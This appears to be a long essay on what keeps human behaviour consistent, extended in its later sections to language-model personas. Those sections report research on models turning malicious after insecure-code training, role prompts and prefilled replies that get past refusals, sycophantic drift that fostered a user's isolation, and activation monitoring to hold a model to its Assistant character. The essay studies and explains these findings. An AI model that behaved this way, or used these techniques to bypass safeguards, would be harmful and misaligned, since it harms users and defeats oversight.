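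Some field experiments have still found sizeable effects. Before a 2006 election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter listing who in the neighbourhood had voted before and promising an updated list afterwards. Turnout in these households was 37.8%, compared with 29.7% among people who got no letter and 31.5% among those whose letter only appealed to civic duty. In California, Erez Yoeli and colleagues invited residents to join a scheme to prevent blackouts. About three times as many joined when the sign-up sheet showed their names to neighbours as when it showed only a code.

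The Michigan letter led about 8 in every 100 recipients to vote. Another 30 or so would have voted anyway, and 62 did not vote even though their neighbours might find out. This suggests that reputation has a modest effect, but the result may understate its total effect, since people who received no letter also had neighbours who might ask whether they had voted. These experiments slightly increase the observation of people who are already observed a lot, so they cannot show how people would behave if nobody ever found out what they did.

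### Two mock prisons

For decades, textbooks offered the Stanford prison study as proof that a role can take over a person's behaviour within days. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, several prisoners became very distressed, and Zimbardo stopped the planned two-week study after six days. Because the roles were assigned at random, the guards were probably no crueller by nature than the prisoners.

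Later evidence has seriously weakened this interpretation. After searching the archives, Thibault Le Texier reported in 2019 that the researchers had given the guards a good deal of guidance on how to treat the prisoners, and had let them think they were helping with the experiment rather than being studied. In a recording that Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Jay Van Bavel analysed the same year, the "warden", one of Zimbardo's students, urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo replied that real guards face much heavier pressure, and that nobody had told his guards to be cruel.

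His reply is partly convincing, because other people's demands are part of any role. But if the guards needed coaching, the study doesn't show that a uniform and a title are enough on their own. The guards also behaved differently from one another in the same role. By Zimbardo's own account, only about a third were cruel, and others were fair or even kind.

Reicher and Haslam ran their own mock prison with the BBC in 2001, using 15 men, and did not coach the guards. The guards were uncomfortable with their authority and never became a united group, while the prisoners grew more united and eventually broke out. Guards and prisoners then set up a commune, which soon ran into trouble, and some of the men were planning a harsher regime when the researchers ended the study after eight days. Zimbardo objected that men who know they are on television will adjust their behaviour. That is true, but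 a television audience also gives them a reason to live up to their assigned roles.

Neither study is strong evidence, because the men in each prison influenced one another, so each study counts as a single case. Together, they are consistent with Greenwood's point that a role affects conduct only if the person at least goes along with it.

### Particular acts and broad traits

Across these studies, specific behaviours often changed a great deal, while broad traits changed little. The share of the men using heroin fell from nearly half to a tenth, whereas starting a job or getting married changes trait scores by a fraction of a standard deviation. This difference does not necessarily mean that surroundings control what people do but leave their personalities alone.

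Part of the contrast, however, comes from averaging. Suppose a new job makes Petra more orderly at work by 0.6 standard deviations, work takes up a third of her waking life, and nothing changes at home. Her average orderliness then rises by only 0.2. A questionnaire about what she is like in general will record a small change, while her colleagues will see a large one, though both reflect the same change in her conduct. Petra may not even report the 0.2 if she now compares herself with her orderly colleagues instead of her old friends.

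The acts in these studies were also unusually open to outside influence. Heroin has to be available before anyone can use it, and signing a sheet takes a few seconds. A letter to the neighbours would be less likely to change how warmly somebody speaks to her children. A fairer comparison would follow the same people through one change of role, record several kinds of behaviour at work and at home, and have the same observers rate their traits before and after.

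The evidence on how people rank against one another supports the surroundings view less than the evidence on averages does. Sheldon's students kept much of their rank order across roles, at least by their own account, and the soldiers' earlier conduct helped to predict their drug use in Vietnam and at home. The coworkers, friends and relatives in Malloy's study showed some agreement, though it was weak, and they agreed most about who is usually on time.

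## How far people choose the surroundings that keep them consistent

Nadia chose to train as a pharmacist, the hospital picked her from several applicants, and she has stayed for years when she could have left. Trait researchers can accept that her colleagues and manager keep her punctual and still argue that her own stable traits help keep her surroundings stable, because a careless person would have avoided such a job, failed to get it or lost it.

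### Selection, evocation and alteration

In 1987 the psychologist David Buss distinguished three ways people come to live in surroundings that match what they are already like. McGraw Hill's *Interpersonal aspects of personality*, a textbook chapter outline, still uses his list. In selection, people enter some situations and avoid others, as when Omar, who likes company, takes a job in sales and turns down one in an archive. Saucier, BelBahar and Fernandez (2007) suggest that such choices may leave people mostly in social worlds that fit their dispositions. In evocation, people provoke responses without meaning to. Luis is late so often that his friends now start eating without him, which gives him even less reason to hurry. In manipulation, which need not be underhand, people alter the situation they are in, as when Petra moves into a messy office and persuades everyone to accept a cleaning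 rota. When researchers contrast selection with influence, they usually count all three processes as selection.

A correlation between role and conduct cannot separate selection from influence. Suppose taxi drivers swear ten times a day and church volunteers once. The job may have made the drivers swear more, or people who already swore a lot may have chosen to drive taxis. If the future drivers swore seven times a day before they took the job and the future volunteers three times before they volunteered, then four of the nine swear words a day between the groups were there beforehand, and the roles can explain at most the other five.

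Selection can also make people look consistent when they change roles. The earlier example of the experimenter and the acquaintance assumed that people got their roles at random, and someone who moved to a new situation and a new random role showed a correlation of only .10 between the two. Suppose instead that people choose both roles, and that the person part correlates .5 with the effect of each role. The covariance between person and role is then .5 × √(.15 × .50) = .137, and the two roles have a covariance of .125 with each other, because the same person chose them. The correlation becomes

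*r* = (.15 + 2 × .137 + .125) / (1.50 + 2 × .137) = .31

People who choose their roles would therefore seem about three times as consistent, although their general tendencies are no stronger than before.

Caspi (2000) reports evidence in *The Child Is Father of the Man* that people have similar difficulties in new surroundings. Observers in Dunedin, New Zealand, classified three-year-olds by temperament. By the age of 21, the children who had shown little self-control tended to be impulsive and unreliable, and had more conflict at work and with people they knew. Few of the people they came into conflict with can have known them at three. This fits evocation, in which other people's reactions to someone's behaviour help to sustain it, but an impulsive adult might quarrel with almost anyone, whether or not such reactions had helped to keep him impulsive.

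### Stability over the years

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 correlations from 152 studies that measured the same people more than once. The figures below are for an interval of 6.7 years. The last column gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two people will still score higher at the end of the interval, assuming scores are normally distributed.

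| Age | Correlation | Same person still higher |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | .31 | 60% |
| College years | .54 | 68% |
| 30 | .64 | 72% |
| 50 to 70 | .74 | 77% |

This pattern fits the role view, since stability rises as people settle into jobs, marriages and neighbourhoods. In a newer meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues combined 189 samples with 178,503 people and found that stability levels off in young adulthood, with little increase after about 25. This fits the role view less well, because many people now settle down later than that. Some studies have found that stability falls in old age, when people retire and lose partners, but Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues note in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (2022) that studies have not found this consistently.

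All these correlations understate how stable people are, because questionnaires contain noise. When Christopher Ferguson corrected for it in 2010, he estimated a stability of .94 for people aged 28 to 34. Such a high figure could still hide a slow drift. If traits drifted at random, with a correlation of .9 from one year to the next, the correlation would fall to .28 after twelve years and .04 after thirty. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) cites an estimate that about 70% of the reliable differences between people do not drift in this way. That estimate depends on a statistical model, but both sides of the debate still have to explain whether something in people or something in their surroundings keeps these differences stable for decades.

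### Dividing stability with twins

Researchers use twin studies to try to separate the two. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, explain the method using a trait with a stability of .60. The twin correlations below are invented to fit their example.

1. Compare twins at one age. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins correlate .50 on the trait and fraternal twins .25, the extra half of the genes has added .25, so all of them together account for .50 of the variance. The other half of the variance is "environment", meaning whatever makes identical twins from the same home differ.
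2. Correlate one twin's score now with the other twin's score several years later. If this gives .40 for identical twins and .20 for fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives .40, the genetic contribution to stability.
3. Subtract this from the correlation between each person's own two scores. Since that is .60, the environment contributes .20.

In symbols,

stability = (*a*₁ × *r*A × *a*₂) + (*e*₁ × *r*E × *e*₂)

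*a*² and *e*² are the genetic and environmental shares of the variance at each age, *r*A is the correlation between genetic influences at the two ages, and *r*E is the correlation between environmental influences. In the example, .5 × .8 = .40 and .5 × .4 = .20. The genetic correlation can be below 1 even though nobody's genes change because, for instance, different genes may matter before and after puberty.

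A fuller version of the method also estimates how much shared surroundings make siblings alike, but researchers seldom find such an effect on personality. *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, which followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood, found none. This counts against the view that a stable home fixes a child's character, though siblings can play different roles in the same family.

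Briley and Tucker-Drob combined 24 studies of 21,057 sibling pairs aged 1 to 86, nearly all twins who had grown up together. Genes accounted for almost 70% of the differences between people near birth and about 40% in adulthood. Over the same years, the remaining genetic influences became steadier, and from about age 30 they hardly changed. These two trends cancelled out, so the genetic contribution to stability stayed almost constant from middle childhood. The environmental contribution began near zero and grew. The table gives estimates from their smooth curves for an interval of about five and a half years.

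| Age at first test | Genetic contribution | Environmental contribution | Sum | Environmental share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | .38 | .17 | .55 | 31% |
| 30 | .38 | .25 | .63 | 40% |
| 60 | .38 | .31 | .69 | 45% |

Nearly all of the rise in stability after childhood therefore comes from the environmental part. This counts in favour of the role view, because some trait researchers had predicted that genetic maturation would produce the rise. A 1993 twin study had also put the genetic share of stability over ten years at about 80%, much higher than these figures.

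### What "environment" means here

The environmental part includes illness, accidents, and chance events in development, as well as jobs and friends, so it isn't a measure of roles. At any one age it also includes measurement error, because random mistakes make identical twins look different. When Briley and Tucker-Drob corrected for error, the environmental share of the differences between people fell from 52% to 31%. Error doesn't inflate the environment's contribution to stability, because random mistakes differ from one measurement to the next. Researchers have also had little success identifying which surroundings matter. In 2000 Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron found that measured features of people's surroundings explained less than 5% of the variance that twin studies attribute to differences in siblings' experiences.

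Surroundings that people choose are a bigger problem, because the twin method can count their effects as genetic. Suppose identical twins who are both sociable by temperament go into sales, and years of talking to customers keep them sociable. Fraternal twins differ more in temperament and more often end up in different kinds of work. The method attributes the identical twins' extra similarity to genes, including whatever their jobs added. Yet both twins might have become quieter if they had been assigned to work alone. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports that common measures of surroundings, such as parenting, social support and life events, are themselves about 25% heritable on average.

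If one identical twin becomes outgoing after a lucky year at school and therefore chooses a job in sales, the twin method counts the job's effects as environmental, even though she selected the job. So the genetic estimate may include some effects of roles, and the environmental estimate may include some effects of selection.

The size of the genetic part is also in some doubt. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites a meta-analysis that put the heritability of personality at about 40%, and notes that twin studies tend to give higher figures than family or adoption studies. If twin studies exaggerate genetic influence, the table understates the environment's shares.

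### People before and after they take a job

Researchers can test selection more directly by measuring people before they enter a role. Roberts, Caspi and Moffitt (2003), in *Work Experiences and Personality Development in Young Adulthood*, studied 910 people from the Dunedin cohort who had answered personality questionnaires at 18 and 26 and described their work at 26, including its prestige, pay and power over others. Personality at 18 predicted the kind of work people had at 26, and that work was related to how their personality had changed since 18. The traits that had led people into a kind of work were also the ones that changed with it.

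Roberts and colleagues call this the corresponsive principle. A teenager who likes to take charge is more likely to get a job with authority, and using that authority makes her even more dominant. A shy person who ends up in telemarketing will probably try to leave before the job changes him much. The study of German recruits described earlier fits this pattern, since less agreeable men were also more likely to choose the army over civilian service.

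The Dunedin result is less conclusive than it looks. People described their jobs at the same time as they took the second questionnaire, so the change in personality may have come before the job. Measurement error alone can also produce the pattern. Suppose that a trait never changes, that the questionnaire has a reliability of .80, and that scores at 18 correlate .27 with the prestige of people's jobs at 26. Among people with equal scores at 18, those who later have more prestigious jobs probably had somewhat more of the trait than the others. They will therefore score higher at 26, by about .06 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prestige, even if the job has had no effect. This false effect appears only for traits that lead people into the job, and those are the traits on which the corresponsive principle predicts a real effect. The ten narrower scales in the Dunedin study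 had reliabilities of .63 to .80 at 18, so the problem could be worse there unless the analysis allowed for it.

More recent studies suggest that selection is the stronger of the two processes, but that neither is very strong. In *Job characteristics and personality change in young adulthood*, Zheng, Hoff and colleagues (2024) followed 1,054 Icelanders from their late teens into their twenties and linked their job titles to 151 expert-rated features of those jobs. A score combining all the features correlated .14 on average with people's initial traits and .10 with how those traits changed. Most of the personality measurements came before people reported a job, so the .10 may partly reflect people who were already changing and then chose work to match.

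Leisure raises the same difficulty. *The Development of Intellect in Emerging Adults* links growth in intellectual curiosity to reading and voluntary courses as well as to jobs that demand new learning, but people presumably read and take such courses because they are already curious.

Surroundings need only maintain a trait, not strengthen it, to keep it stable in the long run. If traits kept growing stronger in the surroundings they had led people into, people would become more and more different from one another as they aged. Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, tested whether people find niches that maintain their traits or niches that intensify them, using data from Swedish twins aged 36 to 91. For neuroticism, extraversion and openness, maintenance generally fitted the data better. The corresponsive principle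 may therefore hold mainly for young adults who are still finding their niche.

### Partners who agree

People also choose company that supports their view of themselves, even when that view is unflattering. William Swann calls this self-verification. In a 1992 study, he and his colleagues asked people to choose between two strangers who had supposedly judged them, one favourably and one unfavourably. Both those who thought well of themselves and those who thought badly of themselves mostly chose the stranger who agreed with them. In another study that year, married people with a low opinion of themselves were more committed to spouses who shared that opinion. A husband who is sure he is awkward in company may therefore live with someone who never expects him to be charming, and a supporter of the role view would then conclude that her expectations keep him awkward.

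Swann and his colleagues found in 1994 that the preference did not extend to people who were only dating, who felt closest to partners who thought highly of them, regardless of how they saw themselves. The findings on married couples also don't show how the agreement arose, since years with a critical spouse could lower a person's opinion of themselves.

An experiment that Swann and Robin Ely published in 1984 bears more directly on whether other people's expectations shape conduct. They led interviewers to expect either an outgoing or a reserved person, when the woman being interviewed saw herself as the opposite. Women who were certain of their self-view generally behaved in line with it. Those who were less certain tended to go along with the interviewer's expectation if the interviewer seemed sure of it. The telephone experiment with the photographs, in which men's expectations affected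 how women behaved, may therefore apply mostly to people who have no firm view of themselves, or to strangers who have no time to correct a false impression.

### How much is left for roles

In twin studies of adults between 30 and 60, the environment accounts for about 40 to 45% of the stability of traits over five or six years. This probably overestimates what roles do independently of the people in them, since it includes illness, chance and some surroundings that people chose. But roles may also contribute to the other 55 to 60%, wherever an inherited tendency keeps someone orderly by leading her into work that demands order. There is therefore a good case that roles explain part of how people stay the same, but a much weaker one that the causes lie outside the people themselves. These figures are for broad traits, mostly self-reported, and not for particular habits such as taking heroin.

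A trait researcher and a role theorist can agree on all this and still disagree about what Nadia would be like if she had not been free to choose her work. To find out, researchers need to study people whose surroundings changed for reasons unrelated to their character, such as people forced to move. After Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of New Orleans in 2005, many released prisoners could not go back to their old neighbourhoods. David Kirk reported in 2009 that those who moved away were substantially less likely to return to prison. Some could still choose where to live, so he used the storm damage to help separate the effect of moving from differences between people who moved and people who did not.

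Conscription by lottery is a cleaner design, because the draw ignores character entirely. Not everyone whose number comes up will serve, and some others will volunteer, so comparing soldiers with civilians would bring selection back in. Researchers compare everyone who was drawn with everyone who was not:

effect of serving = difference in conduct / difference in the share who served

If 60% of the men drawn in a draft lottery serve and 10% of the others do, being drawn raises the chance of serving by 50 percentage points. If the drawn men later score .10 standard deviations higher on orderliness, serving raised orderliness by about .10/.50, or .20 standard deviations, among the men who served because of the draw. This assumes that the draw affects orderliness only through service. Sebastian Galiani and colleagues used the Argentine draft lottery in this way in 2011 and found that conscription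 made men more likely to acquire a criminal record.

An average effect like this shows that a role can change people who did not choose it, but not how well they keep their rank relative to one another. To test that, researchers would have to measure the same men before the draw, during service and some years after it. If roles keep behaviour consistent, the men's earlier rank should predict little while they serve, and the effects of service should fade when they leave. If people stay consistent mainly because they choose their surroundings, the men should gradually return to surroundings like their earlier ones, and to their earlier rank.

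## What could keep a language model's persona stable

Researchers can put copies of the same language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, in different roles. They can't do this with a person, even when a draft lottery puts him in a role he did not choose. They can also wipe a conversation and start again, or adjust the model's inner workings, and see how its answers change.

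### Where a persona comes from

A persona is the character a language model presents, such as a patient tutor or a bad-tempered pirate. It can come from pretraining, later training, written instructions or the conversation so far.

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this requires with a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text in the voices of many characters but doesn't have a usual voice yet.

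In post-training, developers train the base model further on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce replies that are helpful, accurate and harmless. Some write down the character they want, as Anthropic does in the "constitution" for its Claude models. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* stresses that the original constitution was an input to training, so it does not show how the trained model behaves.

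Suppose a hospital then uses the model to answer questions in its pharmacy. The hospital adds instructions, often called a system prompt, telling the model to be a careful pharmacy assistant and never to suggest a dose. The conversation adds more text, including the model's own earlier replies. Little separates the instructions from the conversation, because the model receives both as text. Google's Gemma 3 27B has no separate place for instructions, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) put each persona description in the user's message, just before the task.

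Pretraining and post-training set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The weights normally stay the same between conversations, so they are the nearest thing a model has to lasting traits. Instructions and conversation are more like a person's surroundings.

### Playing the part the text calls for

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave an influential account in which a model's persona depends mostly on the context. It built on an idea published in 2022 by a writer known as janus. On this account, a model given a description of a character continues the text as that character plausibly would. Each exchange then extends or overwrites the description, so a user can lead the model into a very different part, intentionally or not. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had claimed to be in love with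 them. Rejected lovers are common in the text from which models learn, so a conversation that starts to resemble a love story can lead the model to play one.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the persona to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object and sticks to it, but a model may pick nothing and just give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. In the same way, a model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on. In the game, the model could commit to an object by writing it down in notes that the user does not see, which is easier now that many models write out some reasoning before they answer.

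The idea has a simple mathematical form. Before each reply, the probability of a character is proportional to

P(character) × P(text so far | character)

Suppose the starting odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a careful pharmacy assistant over a reckless one, and each exchange fits the reckless character twice as well. After seven exchanges the odds are 99 to 128, so the reckless character is more likely to answer. If the starting odds were a million to one, this would take twenty exchanges. Real models may not contain a list of characters with probabilities, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether they do. They also wrote mainly about base models, so they leave open how much post-training changes the starting odds.

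### A default character

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training picks out one of the characters a model learned in pretraining and refines it into the Assistant. They call this the persona selection model and present it as a development of the role-play idea. On their view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

This would explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code also began to express a desire to harm people. Models trained on essentially the same code did not do this if the user's message in the training examples asked for insecure code. Somebody who adds flaws unasked is probably malicious, while somebody who adds them on request may just be following instructions. Doris would warn against inferring that a person has a broadly bad character from one narrow kind of conduct. The inference may work better for a model that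 learned about character from human writing, if writers portray people as more consistent than they are.

Other evidence also suggests that the Assistant is built from characters the model already had. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that researchers can detect emotional content in a base model's internal activity as accurately as in a version trained to follow instructions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants take on traits from stories about human characters who resemble them, even though the stories contain no direct evidence about the Assistant.

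The default character can also show up where the Assistant is not speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. When the model continued the user's message, the coin selected the harmless task 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model generally favoured the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

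*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) repeated the test on OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of post-training. In the model trained to follow instructions, the preference appeared when developers trained the model to favour the better of two answers. In a parallel model trained to reason at length, the preference did not appear at any stage. So post-training can spread the Assistant's preferences beyond its own replies, but does not always.

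A model may behave consistently without keeping the same persona. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would see the same denial either way, though Bob would be telling the truth. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour comes from such switching, or from the model having goals separate from those of any character it plays.

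Critics doubt that the default character will last as developers do more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument, but points out that the training text contains no real examples of a superintelligent AI. A model trained to become one would therefore have to extrapolate how its character behaves, perhaps in ways people would not endorse. *RL creates split personas* suggests how a model's conduct could change while its character still sounds the same. A well-behaved model is very unlikely to announce that it will cheat, so training has little chance to reward the announcement. The model is more likely to claim that the user would want the shortcut, and training can reinforce that claim.

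Another complaint is that developers never gave the Assistant much of a character. *LLMs roleplay characters* claims that most large laboratories specified how the Assistant should behave and left the model to infer what kind of person behaves that way. Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training could make their account less accurate, but they had not noticed this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

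### Drift during a conversation

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly three open models keep to their default character, the Assistant. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers had the models play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and recorded the average activations for each. They subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a model's position along it shows how close it is to the Assistant.

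The researchers next had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In a separate case study, Qwen 3 32B told a user whose family was worried about them that the user was "touching the edges of something real".

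The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. That would support the situationist view, but a user who is distressed in one message was probably distressed in the one before, so the latest message also carries information about earlier ones.

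Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the last message fixed. The model first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, and then received one of 440 harmful requests. The further it was from the Assistant in its first answer, the more often it complied with the harmful request (*r* = .39 to .52). Since the requests were the same for every role, the difference must have come from the earlier text. But that text included the role description, so the experiment doesn't show that a model stays far from the Assistant once nothing in the conversation keeps it there.

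Instructions can overcome the default character more directly. When the researchers asked the three models harmful questions without giving them a role, 0.5 to 4.5% of the answers were harmful. When they told the models to play a character likely to comply, 65 to 89% were. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. However, none of the three was among the most advanced models, and none used extended reasoning, so other models may be harder to move away from their default character.

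### Traits inside the model

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in models' activations, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, pushing the activations along one of these directions produces the corresponding behaviour, and instructions and further training also shift a model along them. Developers could therefore use persona vectors to check whether new training is changing a model's character.

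Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for the Big Five traits in an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high on the trait and one low. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other. For each trait, they chose a feature that changed the model's answers in the expected direction when they turned it up or down.

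The researchers tested these five features on a separate set of situations in which a user asks for advice and the model chooses between several options. The table shows how often the model chose an option high on the trait. The last column gives the results when the researchers described a personality high or low on the trait in the instructions and didn't change the features.

| Trait | Unaltered model | Feature turned up / down | Instructions for high / low |
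|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% / 63% | 76% / 61% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90% / 83% | 86% / 82% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% / 40% | 57% / 21% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% / 10% | 22% / 13% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% / 52% | 62% / 40% |

The extraversion and neuroticism features clearly changed the model's choices, while the openness feature barely affected them. Turning up extraversion also improved some social skills on another test, such as expressiveness, but made the model worse at managing details. Zhang and colleagues point out that this resembles the advantages and drawbacks of extraversion in people.

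These results show that adjusting a feature can cause trait-like behaviour, but not that the feature keeps the unaltered model consistent. Alcohol makes many people more talkative, but it doesn't explain why some people are more talkative than others at work. The researchers made the same adjustment in every situation, so the consistency came from their intervention. Without it, the feature may be strongly active in one conversation and inactive in the next.

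The percentages are also averages over many situations, so they have the same limitation as Epstein's averages. Turning up extraversion changed a net 21 choices in every 100, which might mean a small shift in every situation or a complete reversal in a fifth of them. To find a trait in the sense of the person–situation debate, researchers would have to measure several models or personas in different situations, without changing the features, and check whether they rank in the same order each time.

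Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked for something closer to Mischel and Shoda's if–then signatures. They sorted questions into 30 topics and had two models each answer them under instructions to adopt opposite personalities. For each topic, they identified the neurons (individual units in the network) that were active much more often under one personality than the other. These neurons differed between topics. On one measure, the largest difference between topics within a single trait was about as large as the difference between traits. Questions on the same topic produced similar patterns of activity.

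This is weaker evidence for a signature than it seems. The researchers displayed the similarity with a statistical method that picks out whatever best separates the topics, and questions on one topic share much of their vocabulary anyway. A signature must also distinguish one individual from others in the same situations. If every model uses different neurons for different topics, that is an effect of the situation, so it belongs to *S*, not *PS*, in the notation used for people.

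The findings still have a practical use. Wei and colleagues adjusted a model's personality using the neurons from topics similar to the current question. A judging model scored how well the answers expressed the intended personality. This method averaged 9.59 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for the best alternatives that did not retrain the model, and its scores varied less.

### How the human supports compare

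A model's instructions resemble the demands of a human role, but there may be no one to enforce them during the conversation. Nadia's colleagues complain if she is late for the handover, whereas a user may be pleased when a pharmacy model breaks its instructions. Lu and colleagues cite work by Li and others in which models kept to their instructed persona much less closely after only a few exchanges, apparently because their attention to the instructions declined. The hospital could repeat its instructions at intervals, much as a manager reminds staff.

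The user's requests can also act as role demands. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen played a dealer in inside information and readily gave unethical advice. The user then asked a series of practical questions of the kind an assistant usually gets, and these moved the model back towards the Assistant. When the user later asked for help with a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs. A supporter of the surroundings view would expect this shift.

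By default, a model carries no reputation between conversations. Even if it treats one user badly, the next conversation starts with no record of it. A product that saves notes and adds them to later conversations changes this somewhat, because earlier conduct becomes part of the text the model continues. But the notes could preserve a bad pattern as easily as a good one.

Descriptions of AI systems in training text can also give later models a sort of reputation. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, who added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text of some models and descriptions of well-behaved ones to that of others. The assistants built from these models behaved worse or better accordingly. Schoolchildren similarly littered less after people told them they were tidy. The model need not care what anyone thinks of it for this to happen, because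 the descriptions are evidence about how an AI assistant behaves.

Commitments can affect a model's behaviour within a conversation. If someone writes the opening of the model's reply for it, such as a cheerful agreement to help, the model will often go on to help even with a request it would normally refuse. It continues as a character who had said yes probably would. But this effect is unreliable. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 is 8, said no and then corrected itself in the same reply. The model's commitments also don't carry over to a new conversation unless someone supplies the old text.

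Also, users and companies choose most of a model's situations, so a model that mostly receives coding questions may look very steady because few people ask it anything else. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have more control. A coding agent, for instance, decides which files to open next. Even an ordinary chatbot can provoke responses that keep its behaviour going in the same direction, a process Buss called evocation in people. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen promised a lonely user that it would always be there, and the user withdrew further from other people, which the model also encouraged. A person or another AI model was playing the user, so the exchange shows how this pattern could develop, but not how often it does with real users.

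Many copies of the same model can run at once, which has no human equivalent. Because they share weights, a developer can test a thousand copies in an afternoon and get the kind of average that took Epstein a month of daily records. But each copy has its own conversation, and one may drift into a strange character while the others remain careful assistants. The copies also share any weakness in the weights. If one pharmacist is easily flattered into breaking a rule, her colleagues may stop her, but another copy of the same model is likely to give in to the same flattery. *The Artificial Self* argues that human ideas of self and identity often do not fit AI systems. With a model, it is unclear whether "the same individual" should mean one conversation, the weights, or the persona.

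Monitoring could replace some of the missing supports. Lu and colleagues propose watching a model's position along the Assistant direction while it is in use, and they tested a way of stopping it from moving too far:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *v* is the Assistant direction, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it. The formula changes the activations only when this position falls below the limit τ, adding just enough of *v* to bring it back to the limit. Applying the formula at several layers in two of the models reduced harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

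People behave differently when they know or suspect that someone is watching. The limit, by contrast, works whether or not the text contains any sign of monitoring, but the improvement lasts only while the limit is in place, since the weights are unchanged. Being close to the Assistant also doesn't fully determine how well a model behaves. When the models played an angel and a demon, the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

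## How consistent persona-driven models are when tested

A hospital that wants to know whether its pharmacy assistant will give in to a pushy customer could simply ask the model. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested when such answers predict what a model then does. They gave 11 models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, questionnaires and four tasks adapted from experiments on people. The tasks covered:

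- risk-taking, in a card game where some cards win points and others lose them, and the model decides how many to turn over;
- sycophancy, or going along with the user, which they scored by how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after hearing a different opinion;
- honesty, which here means whether a model's confidence in its factual answers matches how often it is right, and how far that confidence shifts on a second look;
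- implicit bias, or how far a model pairs social groups with good and bad words along stereotyped lines.

One questionnaire covered the Big Five traits in general, with questions such as whether the model sees itself as cautious. The other followed the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions predict their actions and depend on their opinion of the act, what they think others expect and how much control they feel they have. It covered the task itself, with questions such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, intentions of this kind correlate about .47 with behaviour, whereas broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with a particular act.

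Studies of people usually calculate such correlations across many individuals. Here each correlation comes from about 54 set-ups of a single model, which differed in the model's level of randomness, the wording of its instructions, and which of two contrasting policies the questionnaire asked about. A positive correlation means a model acted more in line with a policy in the set-ups where it endorsed that policy more strongly.

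### One conversation or two

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers about the specific act predicted behaviour on the three tasks other than the bias task with a mean correlation of .40, close to the human figure. The Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at no more than .07 on any of those three tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero.

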